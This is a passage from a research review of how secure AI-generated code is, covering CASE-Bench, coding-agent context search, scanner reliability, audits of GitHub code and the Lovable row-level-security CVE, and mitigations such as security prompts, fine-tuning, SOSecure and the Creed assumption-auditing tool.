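Imitation may also explain why more context stopped helping in CASE-Bench. With one method that selects similar code, the share of secure answers rose from 13.5% to 16.6% as the context limit grew to 8,000 tokens, then fell to 14.6% at 32,000. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of selections that included an insecure example rose from 41% to 90%.

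The way the safeguard was presented also affected performance. Placing it in the middle of a 64,000-token context lowered performance by 5.9 points, compared with 0.6 points in a 4,000-token context. Giving it a neutral name throughout the project lowered performance by 3.1 points, which suggests that models recognise safeguards partly by names such as `check_permission`.

### Why working code stayed exploitable

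The researchers labelled what went wrong in each of the 21,945 correct but exploitable answers from the main experiment. An answer can have more than one label. The last column matches the labels to the explanations compared here.

| Label | Meaning | Ordinary methods | Security methods | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model did not see the project code that a secure solution needed | 46% | 29% | Context mismatch or omitted safeguard |
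| Imitated | The answer closely resembles an insecure exemplar in view | 20% | 9% | Flawed at the source |
| Unused | The model saw a safeguard but neither called it nor reproduced it | 15% | 28% | None of them |
| Misused | The model called the safeguard, but the attack still worked | 9% | 22% | None of them |
| Knowledge | The model left out a general defence that needs nothing from the project | 13% | 12% | Omitted safeguard |
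| Other | For example, a defence against the wrong attack | 6% | 8% | – |

The "Missing" label fits context mismatch best, because the project keeps its protection in one place and the model writes code elsewhere that would be safe only if something else provided that protection. But, as with other generated code that has no known source, the model may simply have omitted a safeguard, which would explain these answers equally well. The 46% for ordinary methods is therefore an upper limit on what mismatch could explain, and probably too high, since many of these answers would have failed even with the safeguard in view.

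Giving models context from the security methods mostly changed how their answers failed. For every 100 answers, the number labeled "missing" fell from 20.6 to 12.3, but the number labeled "unused" or "misused" rose from 10.7 to 21.3. The share of answers that were correct but exploitable fell by only about two percentage points.

"Unused" and "misused" don't fit any of the explanations well. The safeguard was in the model's context, but the model failed to apply it correctly, as in the OpenEMR answers that checked the permission too late. Similarly, in Kabanov's study, the model named the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote vulnerable code.

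A manual check found that 94% of the "missing" labels were correct, but only 72% of the "imitated" ones. The labels also show that a feature was present, such as an exemplar in view, but don't prove that it caused the flaw. The experiments with single elements are better evidence of causes.

One smaller group of exploitable answers is closer to true context mismatch. In 51 tasks, the developers' fix had also changed other files, which stayed vulnerable during the test. In 14% of the correct but exploitable answers to these tasks, the model protected its own code but relied on a value that another function had supplied without checking. The new code would have been safe if that function had checked the value.

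### What coding agents looked for

A coding agent chooses its own context by searching the project. Yu and colleagues ran Claude Code and the research tool SWE-agent on all 145 tasks, three times per task in each setup. The agents could read and run the whole project but could change only the gap.

| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Saw the safeguard | Saw an insecure exemplar, where one existed |
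|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 | 71.0% | 16.1% | 27% | 43% |
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 16.6% | 29% | 46% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 18.4% | 36% | 51% |

The agents wrote more working code than the same models did with the best ordinary selection of project code, but their code was about as secure. They read 16 to 26 times as much code but came across the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs.

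Of the agents' searches, 71% concerned what the code should do, such as handling a file format, and 9% named a security concept. A search for a project's own permission function would count as functional if the function's name contained no security term, but classifying such searches by purpose raised the security share only to 13%. The task descriptions didn't mention security, so the agents mostly searched for what they had been asked to build.

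The agent's answers were secure in 34.5% of runs where it saw the safeguard and used it, 15.8% where it saw the safeguard but didn't use it, and 12.7% where it never saw it. The agent didn't use the safeguard in 41% of the runs where it saw it. The differences in security may be partly because safeguards are easier to find in easier tasks. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks, seeing the safeguard was still associated with higher odds of a secure answer. However, these comparisons depend on the agent's own choices, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled edits.

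### Scanners and exploit tests disagree

To compare static analysis with the exploit test, the researchers also ran two scanners, CodeQL and Joern, on the 28,984 answers that worked, with rules chosen for each task's weakness:

| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner found nothing | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Scanner raised an alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The scanners and the exploit test disagreed on 36.8% of the answers. The scanners missed 40% of the exploitable answers, such as those with an off-by-one limit, and flagged 27% of those that resisted the attack. They classified 48% of the working code as secure, twice the 24% that withstood the exploit test.

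Their alarms were right 87% of the time, but random alarms would have been right 76% of the time, because 76% of the working answers were exploitable. In *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 CodeQL alarms on Java code by hand and found that only 44.9% were correct. A scanner's accuracy on one collection of code is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, where flaws may be rarer.

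The choice of test also changes which methods look best. ProCC-Multi and CodeGuarder did best on the scanners, while Claude Code's selection and the path from source to sink did best on the exploit test. Yu and colleagues suggest that scanners give better scores to code that merely contains defensive patterns.

An exploit test can instead miss real flaws, because an answer that resists one attack may fail against another. For 40 tasks, the researchers wrote three variants of each attack, and these succeeded against 7.3% of the answers that had resisted the original. Some of the 1,901 alarms may therefore be real flaws that the attack didn't trigger.

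### How far the results carry

The 12.6% doesn't measure how often models write secure code in general, because every task comes from a place where human programmers had already made a mistake, and the selection favours vulnerabilities that researchers can rebuild and attack. Six projects supply 67 of the 145 tasks, but weighting every project equally changed the results only slightly.

Yu and colleagues estimate that their study could miss differences smaller than about 5.6 points. Each ordinary method's gain in security was below that, so some may help a little. They also rebuilt the selection methods in a common framework, and the rebuilt versions may not match the original tools exactly.

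Models may also have seen some of the repaired code in training. Rewriting 40 tasks so that the code looked different but did the same thing changed the share of secure answers by at most 1.6 points. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the main results, but this test can't rule it out.

### Earlier tests inside real projects

CASE-Bench grew out of *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 120 tasks from some of the same researchers. *A.S.E* judged security with static rules and had no functional tests, so broken code could pass as secure. Several other benchmarks have since added functional tests.

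*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) had models fill gaps in 27 C and C++ projects, then ran the completed code on an input known to crash the vulnerable version. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, the set that Kabanov later used. Its tasks have agents add features to Python projects where human programmers had once added them insecurely. Wang and colleagues built their Java tasks from CodeQL alarms and used a panel of models to filter out false alarms.

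| Benchmark | Tasks | Best share working and secure | Achieved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench | 318 | 53.5% | The agent OpenHands with OpenAI's o3 |
| SusVibes | 186 | 12.9% | SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro |
| RealSec-bench | 105 | Under 6% | All five models, without an agent |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | 450 | 25.1% | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 |

The percentages aren't comparable because the tasks, tests and models all differ. SecRepoBench uses only vulnerabilities whose fix changed a single function, which probably leaves out many that depend on code elsewhere.

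SecRepoBench also reports more favourable results for agents. Giving a model an agent's tools raised the share of its answers that both worked and were secure by 13.7 percentage points on average. But SecRepoBench compared agents with models that had seen only five similar functions from the project, while Yu and colleagues compared them with the best of their ordinary methods. Missing checks were the most common flaw in the best agent's working answers. In one case, the agent did not check that a position lay inside a word before reading from it, although it had access to the code that calculated the position.

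Wang and colleagues had already found that selecting project code helps models write working code more than it helps them write secure code. One of their methods followed the path of untrusted data, much like the source-to-sink path in CASE-Bench, but its results were inconsistent, which they attribute to the method often leaving out helper functions needed for the code to compile. The CASE-Bench version also collects the conditions that guard the path. When Yu and colleagues removed those conditions, the security gain from this version shrank from 6.0 points to 1.2.

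An example from SusVibes shows that whether a function is safe can depend on the code that calls it. Django, a web framework, calls `verify_password` during sign-in. If an account has no usable password, the function still runs a fake check so that it takes the usual time. An agent wrote a version that returned immediately in that case, which gave the right answers but created the same kind of timing leak as PolarLearn's sign-in function. Comparing passwords doesn't require the delay, and the faster version would be harmless in a program that never accepts sign-ins from strangers.

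*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports results from the security company Endor Labs on SusVibes tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code in 87.2% of tasks and secure working code in 37.4%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 82.1% and 34.1%. Haynes describes a jump in the secure share of working code from about 30% to about 42%, but the earlier Claude Opus 5 had already reached 43.9%. The newest models therefore completed more tasks than Opus 5, but no larger share of their working code was secure.

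The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* varied how much of a project the model had to write. It tested each of 150 vulnerabilities in three tasks, where the model had to write a missing function, file or source tree, the last of which could run to several thousand lines or more. Models completed fewer of the larger tasks but were no less secure on them, although they had less existing code to learn from. The best model secured only 12% of the vulnerabilities at all three sizes. Where the protection depended on a policy that the task description didn't state, almost none of the answers were secure, which agrees with the low scores for access control in CASE-Bench.

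## Public repositories: vulnerabilities in code attributed to AI

Several research groups have examined code published on GitHub to study vulnerabilities in AI-generated code from ordinary projects, whose frequency the CASE-Bench results don't show. The groups first had to work out which code an AI tool had written, and most then recorded only the type of each weakness. One incident, involving apps built with the service Lovable, is documented well enough to examine as a case of context mismatch.

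### Files whose comments name an AI tool

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, looked for code whose comments credit an AI tool. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for phrases naming four tools, such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". Most of the 82,413 results were duplicates or documents. The researchers kept 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, then dropped 586 in which the phrase was not in a comment. ChatGPT accounted for about 95% of the code.

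CodeQL flagged 861 of the remaining 7,117 files (12.1%) for at least one weakness with a CWE number. But the researchers had set it to check code quality as well as security, and the CWE catalogue covers both. In all three languages, the most common finding in ChatGPT's code was a variable that the program sets but never uses. Such variables made up 136 of the 238 findings in Copilot's Python code. They are rarely security holes, so the share of files with a real security weakness is probably well below 12.1%.

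The comparison between tools is also unreliable. The paper reports one weakness per 1,739 lines of Python for Copilot and one per 399 for ChatGPT, and suggests Copilot for Python on that basis. Dividing the paper's totals gives 163 lines per weakness for Copilot and 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the order.

Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the AI attribution comment as AI-generated. The first weakness typically appeared 43 lines below that comment, where a person may have written the code. The study had no human-written files for comparison.

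These data can't separate context mismatch from code that was flawed at the source. For example, ChatGPT's JavaScript had 81 findings for code that doesn't limit repeated login attempts. Many websites impose that limit on a separate server that receives requests first. Code written for such a website would be safe there but unsafe without that server, which is context mismatch. But a model could also have omitted the limit because nobody asked for it. The researchers did not look at the rest of each project, and they took severity from the average score of published vulnerabilities of the same type.

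### Changes submitted by coding agents

Coding agents leave a clearer record when they submit their own work. On GitHub, they do this through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) started with 33,596 pull requests that five agents had opened in projects with more than 100 stars. They selected those whose text contained words such as "injection" or "crash", then used a language model to discard those unrelated to security, which left 675. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change and counted only the new findings.

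In 104 cases (15.4%), the change introduced at least one finding. The most common type, with 306 findings, was a search pattern that can run extremely slowly on certain texts. However, 289 of these came from 15 rejected pull requests by Copilot, so the ranking of types depends on a few unusual cases.

Maintainers merged 354 of the 675 pull requests. The study's figures for each agent imply that they merged 51 of the 104 with a new finding (49%) and 303 of the other 571 (53%), so a finding made little difference. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that reviewers often miss these weaknesses. Some reviewers may instead have judged the flagged code harmless in their project, as did the owners who told Verdi and colleagues that their programs would not be exposed online.

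The researchers didn't scan similar pull requests by people, so the 15.4% doesn't show that agents do worse. Security work also touches riskier code than most changes do. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used the same scanner to look for security problems in 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) marked as coming from an AI tool, and 5,142 of them (1.7%) introduced a security finding. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests that drew no discussion, found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. That figure can include changes that add one flaw and remove another, but in all three studies, most changes by AI tools triggered no new security alert.

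Across all the commits, the tools introduced about 1.5 times as many security findings as they removed. Liu and colleagues think this is because security fixes require a deeper understanding of a program's logic and context. But new code usually adds findings whoever writes it, and the study included no human commits for comparison. The researchers checked 99 findings by hand and confirmed 86% of them. Nearly 90% of all findings concerned maintainability, so that sample probably contained only about five security findings.

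One example from Liu and colleagues shows how a context mismatch could begin. In a project called hysteria2, Copilot added a line that passes a command to the operating system's command interpreter. Semgrep flags this as a command injection risk. The whole command is fixed text in the program, so no outsider can influence it. They point out that the line would become dangerous if untrusted input later reached the command. A later commit removed the risky setting before that happened.

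They count such lines as security debt, along with flaws that attackers could exploit immediately. The total of 22,687 security findings therefore mixes code that is unsafe now with code that would be unsafe elsewhere. The most common finding, with 8,677 cases, is a file path built with `path.join` or a similar function. The Node.js file server has the same pattern, and in that case most of the flagged programs that Akhoundali and colleagues could run withstood the attack.

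### Whole apps on the public internet

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined finished apps in the setting where people use them. "Vibe coding" means describing an app in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write it. They found 9,041 projects made with Claude Code or Lovable in which the first commit, at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the lines were marked as the agent's. Of these, 984 were publicly accessible web apps, and they audited a random sample of 200.

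Four combinations of AI agents and security instructions searched each app, producing 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates and confirming that AI had introduced the flaws, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether a user's input could reach the flawed code and tried a harmless probe against the running app. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining candidates, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities. The researchers found at least one in 91% of the apps. Most of the vulnerabilities were broken access control, injection or faulty sign-in.

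This is better evidence of real danger than a scanner's alert, because the researchers knew the app was public and checked whether an attack could work there. They give no figure for comparable apps written by people. They also chose only apps that were online, so the result doesn't apply to the larger number of projects with no public site.

Deng and colleagues identified eight recurring kinds of failure and grouped them by whether the cause lay in the agent's memory, goals or knowledge. A memory failure could cause a mismatch inside one app, for instance if the agent writes a new page that assumes an earlier page has already checked the user. But the agents built these apps from scratch, so there was usually no earlier program in which the code could have been safe. The study can show which safeguards an app lacked, but seldom whether they had been present somewhere else.

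### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) runs the Vibe Security Radar, which collects public vulnerability advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It uses Git, the system that records a project's changes, to find the commits that introduced the faulty lines, and checks those commits for the marks of 40 AI tools. A language model then judges whether the marked commit caused the vulnerability.

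Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had linked 78 CVEs to AI tools by 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The search covered 46,831 advisories from May 2025 onwards, but the program could trace a fix for only 24% of them, so the 78 cases came from about 11,200 advisories.

The number of vulnerabilities attributed to AI-generated code rose quickly. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, published in April 2026, reports about 18 cases for the last months of 2025 and 56 for the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists six in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. Wider use of AI tools would produce such a rise even if their code were no less secure than before. The count also depends on how many people look for flaws and how many tools mark their code as AI-generated.

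Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the number is a lower bound and not a ratio. The other advisories may also involve AI-written code in which the researchers found no trace of AI. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, which had more than 300 security advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written. The team could confirm only about 20 cases because most of the traces were gone.

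The tracker's entries describe the flaws in more detail than a CWE number does, and some of the flaws clearly depend on the setting. CVE-2026-3503 is a flaw in the wolfSSL library's encryption code. On certain small chips, an attacker with physical access can disturb the calculation and learn secret keys. The same calculation would be safe from this attack on a server in a locked room. In CVE-2026-32021, OpenClaw checked its list of approved senders against display names in a chat service, which senders could change themselves. That check would work in a service where only administrators can set names.

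Neither entry shows that anyone had used the code safely in such a place. For each case, the language model describes the root cause and how the commit led to the flaw, but the tracker doesn't cover where the AI tool got the code or what the code relied on there. SSLab's data can therefore identify a failed assumption in some cases, but can't show that the assumption used to hold.

### Lovable apps that query the database from the browser

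The best-documented candidate for context mismatch is CVE-2025-48757, a flaw in apps made with Lovable. Lovable builds web apps from a user's description, and Deng and colleagues cite a figure of more than eight million users by early 2026. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Matt Palmer, who reported the flaw, attributes it to the design of Lovable's apps, which do most of their work in the browser and rely on outside services to store data and sign users in.

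In many web apps, the browser sends a request to a program on the developer's server. That program checks who is asking and queries the database. In a Lovable app the browser can query the database itself. Suppose a shop's app contains this line, in simplified form, to show customers their own orders:

```
database.table("orders").where(customer = current_user)
```

If the line runs on a server that has verified the user, it returns only that customer's orders. In a browser, it shows the right orders to anyone who uses the page normally, but visitors control what their browser sends, so they can leave out the condition and request every order. The browser sends a key with the query, but the key is public and identifies only the app.

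Row-level security can prevent this. The database keeps a rule for each table, such as "a user may read a row only if it belongs to them", and applies it to every query. A visitor who removes the condition in the browser still gets only their own rows. The protection fails if nobody sets up a rule, or if the rule is too permissive, for example by allowing every signed-in user to read every order.

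| | A server program queries the database | The browser queries the database |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the query | The developer | Any visitor |
| Where the permission check can be | In the server program or the database | In the database |
| If the database has no rules for rows | Safe if the server program checks every request | Strangers may be able to read or change the data |

Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, calls the default rules in Lovable projects insufficient and says they could fail to match the app's business logic. Someone without an account could then read personal data and credentials, and in some projects change the data. Palmer discovered the problem on 20 March 2025.

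The official record, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), published in the US National Vulnerability Database on 29 May, states that inadequate row-level rules in Lovable up to 15 April 2025 let strangers read or write arbitrary tables of the generated sites. It lists the weakness as incorrect authorization and marks the entry as disputed. Lovable objects that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and still noted the dispute after its last update in April 2026.

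Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* says that more than 170 apps were exposed and that Lovable's response was widely criticised. Superblocks sells its own app-building software, so its account of another supplier's failure should be read with some caution. Neither the official record nor Palmer's description of the flaw depends on Superblocks' count.

Two of the three questions that separate the explanations have clear answers here. The failed assumption was that the database would refuse any row the user may not see. The same line of code would be safe in an app whose database rules were correct, whereas the 2010 file server was unsafe everywhere.

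It is harder to tell whether the code was safe at its source. A model may have learned to write such queries from programs that ran them on a server, or from browser apps whose database rules were in a separate file. Either would be context mismatch, but nobody has traced the generated code to a program of this kind. Lovable's system also wrote the code for the same design in which it failed, and someone who asked for a shop probably didn't mention row-level rules, so the case also fits an omitted safeguard. It is still a strong candidate for mismatch because the missing condition is so clear.

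Lovable's reply is about who has to provide that condition. A professional developer who chooses to let browsers query a database can reasonably take responsibility for writing its rules. But Lovable's customers include people who can't program, and an app without the rules looks the same to its owner as an app with them. These customers would need to know about the assumption before they could take responsibility for it.

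### How reliably the audits identify AI-generated code

No audit can find all AI-generated code, and each method misses different parts of it:

| Work | What marks code as AI-generated | What it misses or wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | A comment naming the tool | Misses unmarked code and includes human code below the comment |
| Rabbi and colleagues | An agent opened the pull request | Misses AI-generated code that people submit themselves |
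| Liu and colleagues | A tool's name or address in the commit record | Misses tools that leave no trace and may include lines a person edited |
| Deng and colleagues | An agent's mark on at least 90% of commits and lines | Misses projects that people and AI wrote together |
| Vibe Security Radar | A tool's mark on the commit that caused a published flaw | Misses commits without marks and flaws without a public fix |

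*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) uses another clue, the messages of people who repair code. Its researchers searched for commits that mention a fix, a problem, a cause and an AI tool close together, such as a bug "caused by Copilot", and read 914 candidates by hand. The collection includes only flaws that somebody noticed, repaired and blamed on the tool by name, so the method is useful for describing mistakes but not for measuring how common they are.

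Weaker clues would find more code but with less certainty. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of the commits that repair published vulnerabilities, separates direct evidence, such as a commit that credits Claude, from configuration files that show only that a project uses an agent. Such files don't show which commits an AI wrote, so Liu and colleagues reject them as evidence. Their stricter rule was accurate in a hand check of 100 marked commits, where all 99 that were still available were correctly attributed. The check supports the attribution of the commits they included but doesn't show how many they missed.

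Projects that disclose AI use may also differ from the rest. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that their method favours student work, less experienced developers and projects that are careful about documentation. About 61% of their projects had no stars. Rabbi et al. and Liu et al. required at least 100 stars, so they studied better-known projects, where more people may review a change. The figures of 12.1% of files and 15.4% of pull requests therefore cover different groups of programmers as well as different units of code.

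The marks also distort comparisons between tools. Georgia Tech notes that Claude Code and Copilot account for most of its cases partly because they leave the clearest marks. The tools also do different work, and one that often changes sign-in code has more chances to break it. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), security-related changes made up 14.6% of Claude Code's closed pull requests but 1.3% of those from OpenAI's Codex.

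SSLab plans to recognise AI-generated code by its style, such as how it names variables and handles errors, which would let it examine code that carries no mark of an AI tool. That would reduce the undercount, but the results would then depend on how often the detector mistakes a person's code for a model's.

Even perfect attribution would identify only who wrote or last changed a line, and that person or tool did not always cause the mismatch. Suppose a person wrote `get_record` years ago for the administrator's menu, and a coding agent now connects it to a public web address without changing the function. If a scanner flagged the missing check in `get_record`, Liu and colleagues' method would not attribute the finding to the agent, because it includes only findings on lines that a commit changed. If the maintainers later repaired the function itself, a search for whoever wrote the repaired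 lines would lead to the person, and the radar could miss the agent's part in the vulnerability.

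## Prompts, retrieval, warnings and checks: what reduced insecure code

The audits of public code seldom showed how a flaw arose, but the right countermeasure depends on the cause. A written requirement can add a safeguard missing from the original request, a warning can stop somebody from copying a snippet with a known flaw, and an audit of assumptions can find a mismatch between the code and its new context. Researchers have tested examples of most of these measures, usually by counting scanner findings. CASE-Bench showed that such counts can differ widely from the results of real attacks, so most of the percentage gains below are less certain than they appear.

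### Asking for the safeguards

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested the effect of naming the missing safeguards in the request. The test used specifications for 100 web applications, from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several user roles. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with the same added paragraph of security requirements, such as salted password hashing, secure cookies and access control. Scanners then examined the code of all 400 applications and probed the ones that would run.

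The paragraph reduced the number of findings per application by 35%, from about 20 to between 13 and 14, and worked about equally well with both agents. Most of the improvement was in missing security headers, cookie settings and overly detailed error messages. Almost every public website needs these protections, so someone can ask for them in a general instruction without knowing anything about the program. High-severity findings in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54.

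Agents that received the requirements installed about twice as many libraries, and high-severity warnings about known flaws in those libraries rose from 198 to 344. Andročec traced all the warnings from newly added libraries to three packages. The twelve applications that used alternatives had no such warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three packages averaged 5.1. Specifying in the prompt which libraries to use might therefore avoid most of these warnings, but only twelve applications used the alternatives, and the agents chose the libraries themselves.

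The agents also added unnecessary protection. Twenty of the Node.js specifications described an application without users or accounts. The agents installed a sign-in or session library in 36 of 38 such applications when the request included the paragraph, and in 17 of 38 when it didn't. The paragraph was the same for every application. Andročec recommends adapting the requirements to whom the application has to trust.

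Andročec did not confirm that any finding was exploitable and checked only whether each application would build and start, not whether its features worked. The experiment also had no control paragraph of the same length on another subject, so we can't tell whether the effect came from the security requirements or from a longer, more detailed request.

The 35% looks inconsistent with CASE-Bench and *Broken by Default*, where general security instructions made little difference. Andročec's test differed in that the paragraph named specific protections and the agents were starting from scratch, so they could still choose every default. Andročec expects much less benefit when an agent edits the logic of an existing project, where the defaults are already set. Code with visible defences may also have scored better on the scanners, as may have happened in CASE-Bench.

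### Changing the prompt or changing the model

A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on secure code. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with three ways of writing the prompt. They gave five models ten unfinished programs in each of four programming languages and scanned 9,600 completions, mainly with CodeQL. The models included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but none from 2026. The ranges below run from the model that improved least to the one that improved most.

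| Method | What the researchers did | Fall in total severity of findings | Fall in number of flagged programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure examples | Showed the model insecure code and told it not to write code like that | 9–34% | 4–23% |
| Checklist | Listed general rules, such as validating all input | 40–50% | 28–43% |
| Self-written instructions | Had the model write a prompt for secure coding, then used that prompt | 53–69% | 40–54% |
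| Fine-tuning | Trained the model on secure programs | 76–83% | 63–68% |

Fine-tuning did best, but the comparison favours it because the training examples included secure completions of the ten test programs. Results were mixed on three new programs with the same types of weakness. GPT-4.1 improved more on the new Python programs than on the original ones (83% against 74%), while a DeepSeek model improved less on the new Java programs (61% against 79%). Some of the training therefore carries over to new code, at least for weaknesses that the examples covered.

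Most combinations of model and method eliminated SQL injection, but input validation flaws and missing limits on repeated requests were much harder to fix. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of those tasks. These protections may also depend more on code that isn't in the model's input.

The insecure examples helped least, and in JavaScript the number of flagged programs rose by an average of 5.6%. The researchers suspect that the examples reinforced the pattern they were meant to discourage. If so, insecure code in a real project could mislead agents even more, since it isn't labeled as insecure.

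Each method also introduced new flaws. A weakness type absent from the original code appeared in about 11% of cases after fine-tuning and in 20–23% with the three kinds of prompt (averages of the published figures across the models). One common example was a search pattern the model had added to validate input, which could run extremely slowly on certain texts. Some of the revised code also worked less well. GPT-5's JavaScript passed 97% of its functional tests at first and 77% after the prompt with insecure examples.

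### Showing the model what critics said about similar code

Flawed and outdated snippets often have a correction or a critical comment somewhere, but it rarely reaches the people who copied them. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2025), in *SOSecure*, built a system that brings such comments to a language model after it has written code:

1. It keeps a collection of Stack Overflow answers with at least one comment that contains a security term, such as "vulnerable" or "deprecated". The collection has 43,338 answers for Python and 2,000 for C.
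2. When a model has written some code, the system searches the collection for answers whose code shares many of the same words, especially the names of libraries and functions.
3. It gives the model those answers with their comments and asks it to revise its code if necessary.

Searching after the code is written makes sense, because a request such as "run this command" would seldom turn up a discussion of command injection, while the code contains the function that commenters have criticised.

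Mukherjee and Hellendoorn tested the system with GPT-4o mini on three collections of Python code and used CodeQL to check whether each flaw was gone. The table shows the share of flaws the model fixed. The flaw counts for the first two collections are calculated from the published percentages.

| Collection | Asked only to review the code | Also told the type of weakness, with a description | Shown the discussions |
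|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM (53 flaws) | 49.1% | 60.4% | 71.7% |
| LLMSecEval (23 flaws) | 56.5% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| LMSys, from real chatbot conversations (240 flaws) | 37.5% | 63.3% | 96.7% |

The discussions helped more than naming the weakness, but most of the gain on LMSys came from code injection, which made up 188 of the 240 flaws and 120 of the 142 additional fixes. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn also use this label for web applications that leave Flask's debug mode on, a problem they saw in many of the examples.

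Debug mode is another example of context mismatch. It helps developers find errors, but it can let visitors run code if it stays on in a public application. One retrieved comment called it a good habit "for projects like these". The model turned it off anyway, so it must have relied on its existing security knowledge rather than on the comment. In another case, the model fixed a flaw in how the code read XML, although none of the retrieved comments mentioned it. None of the comparison systems received unrelated discussions, so some of the benefit may come from prompting the model to look at the code again.

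Code can still be insecure after a scanner stops flagging it. In the paper's main example, a web page takes a command from the visitor and passes it to the operating system's command interpreter. The revised version splits the command into words and runs it without the interpreter. This prevents visitors from attaching a second command, but they can still choose which program the server runs. The revised code counted as secure because the scanner no longer flagged it.

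The system also depends on somebody having noticed the flaw. It fixed none of the three path traversal flaws in C.

### Warning the person who copies

Verdi and colleagues built a browser extension that warns developers about vulnerable C++ snippets on Stack Overflow. When a developer opens an answer, the extension looks up the answer's number in a database of such snippets. If it finds a match, it explains the problem and recommends similar snippets from other answers that don't have the flaw. The database is on a server, so experts could add snippets and languages without changing the extension.

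Of the 15 project owners who replied to the researchers, 14 agreed that an automatic check would be useful, and seven wanted it as a browser extension. But the extension is only a proof of concept, and the researchers did not measure whether it changes what people copy.

Judging by the Android snippets, ordinary warnings don't seem to be enough. The extension differs by offering other code to copy. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn cite some evidence for this approach from later work by Fischer and colleagues, in which nudges towards safer code improved Android developers' choices.

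The extension would not help with copies already in a project. It could also give the wrong advice to owners like the eight who kept flawed code in programs that were not exposed online, because the database records whether a snippet is vulnerable but not under what conditions. A warning that included the condition, such as "unsafe if strangers can supply the text", would be more useful to these developers and to anyone who later copies their code.

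### Inferring what the code takes for granted

Creed, the auditing tool by Liu and Böhme, addresses context mismatch most directly because it looks for assumptions rather than for known patterns of bad code. It consists of a single prompt that takes a language model through several steps. For `get_record`, they might go as follows:

1. Identify what the function does, both in detail (it queries a database) and as a whole (it returns a patient's record).
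2. Infer what the programmer must have believed: whoever calls this function has checked that the user may read this record.
3. Judge whether the belief is reasonable by ordinary security standards. This one is, because many programs check permissions before calling such a function.
4. Work out when the belief would be false, for example if a web page passes on a number from its address without checking who is asking.
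5. Report the possible flaw together with its cause and the conditions it requires.

Creed leaves it to a person to check whether any caller meets those conditions.

Creed's recall, the share of known flaws that it found and explained, was 78% (39 of 50). The best comparison method, which asked the same model to think like a security expert, reached 68%. Removing the step that identifies actions lowered Creed's recall to 60%, and removing either of the two checks on the belief lowered it to 66%.

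Liu and Böhme also ran Creed on the repaired functions. It reported the flaw only in the vulnerable version in 33 of the 50 pairs, and in both versions in six pairs.

They then checked the first finding for each of the 50 functions by hand. Thirty-seven were real flaws, including 14 they had not been looking for. In ten of the 13 false alarms, Creed had correctly identified when the function would be unsafe, but a caller or another function already prevented those conditions. These ten alarms describe possible future mismatches, because the functions would be unsafe in a program without that protection.

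To shorten the review, Liu and Böhme tried having other AI agents debate the findings and remove weak ones. This cut the number of findings per matched flaw from 7.9 to 2.8, but recall fell to 36%. Someone who read only the first three findings for each function would still catch 72% of the flaws.

Creed also can't infer a rule that exists only in the organisation. One flaw it missed let users share files they didn't have permission to download. The application's policy forbade this, but general security practice doesn't.

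Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, try to recover such rules from the rest of the project. Their system summarises what the project protects and whom it trusts, then compares a suspicious function with similar code. In the virtualisation library libvirt, for example, a function that changed a timeout did not reject users with read-only access. The function looked correct on its own, but comparable functions had the check. Of 35 known flaws in C and C++ projects, the system found 20 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 with GPT-5.4.

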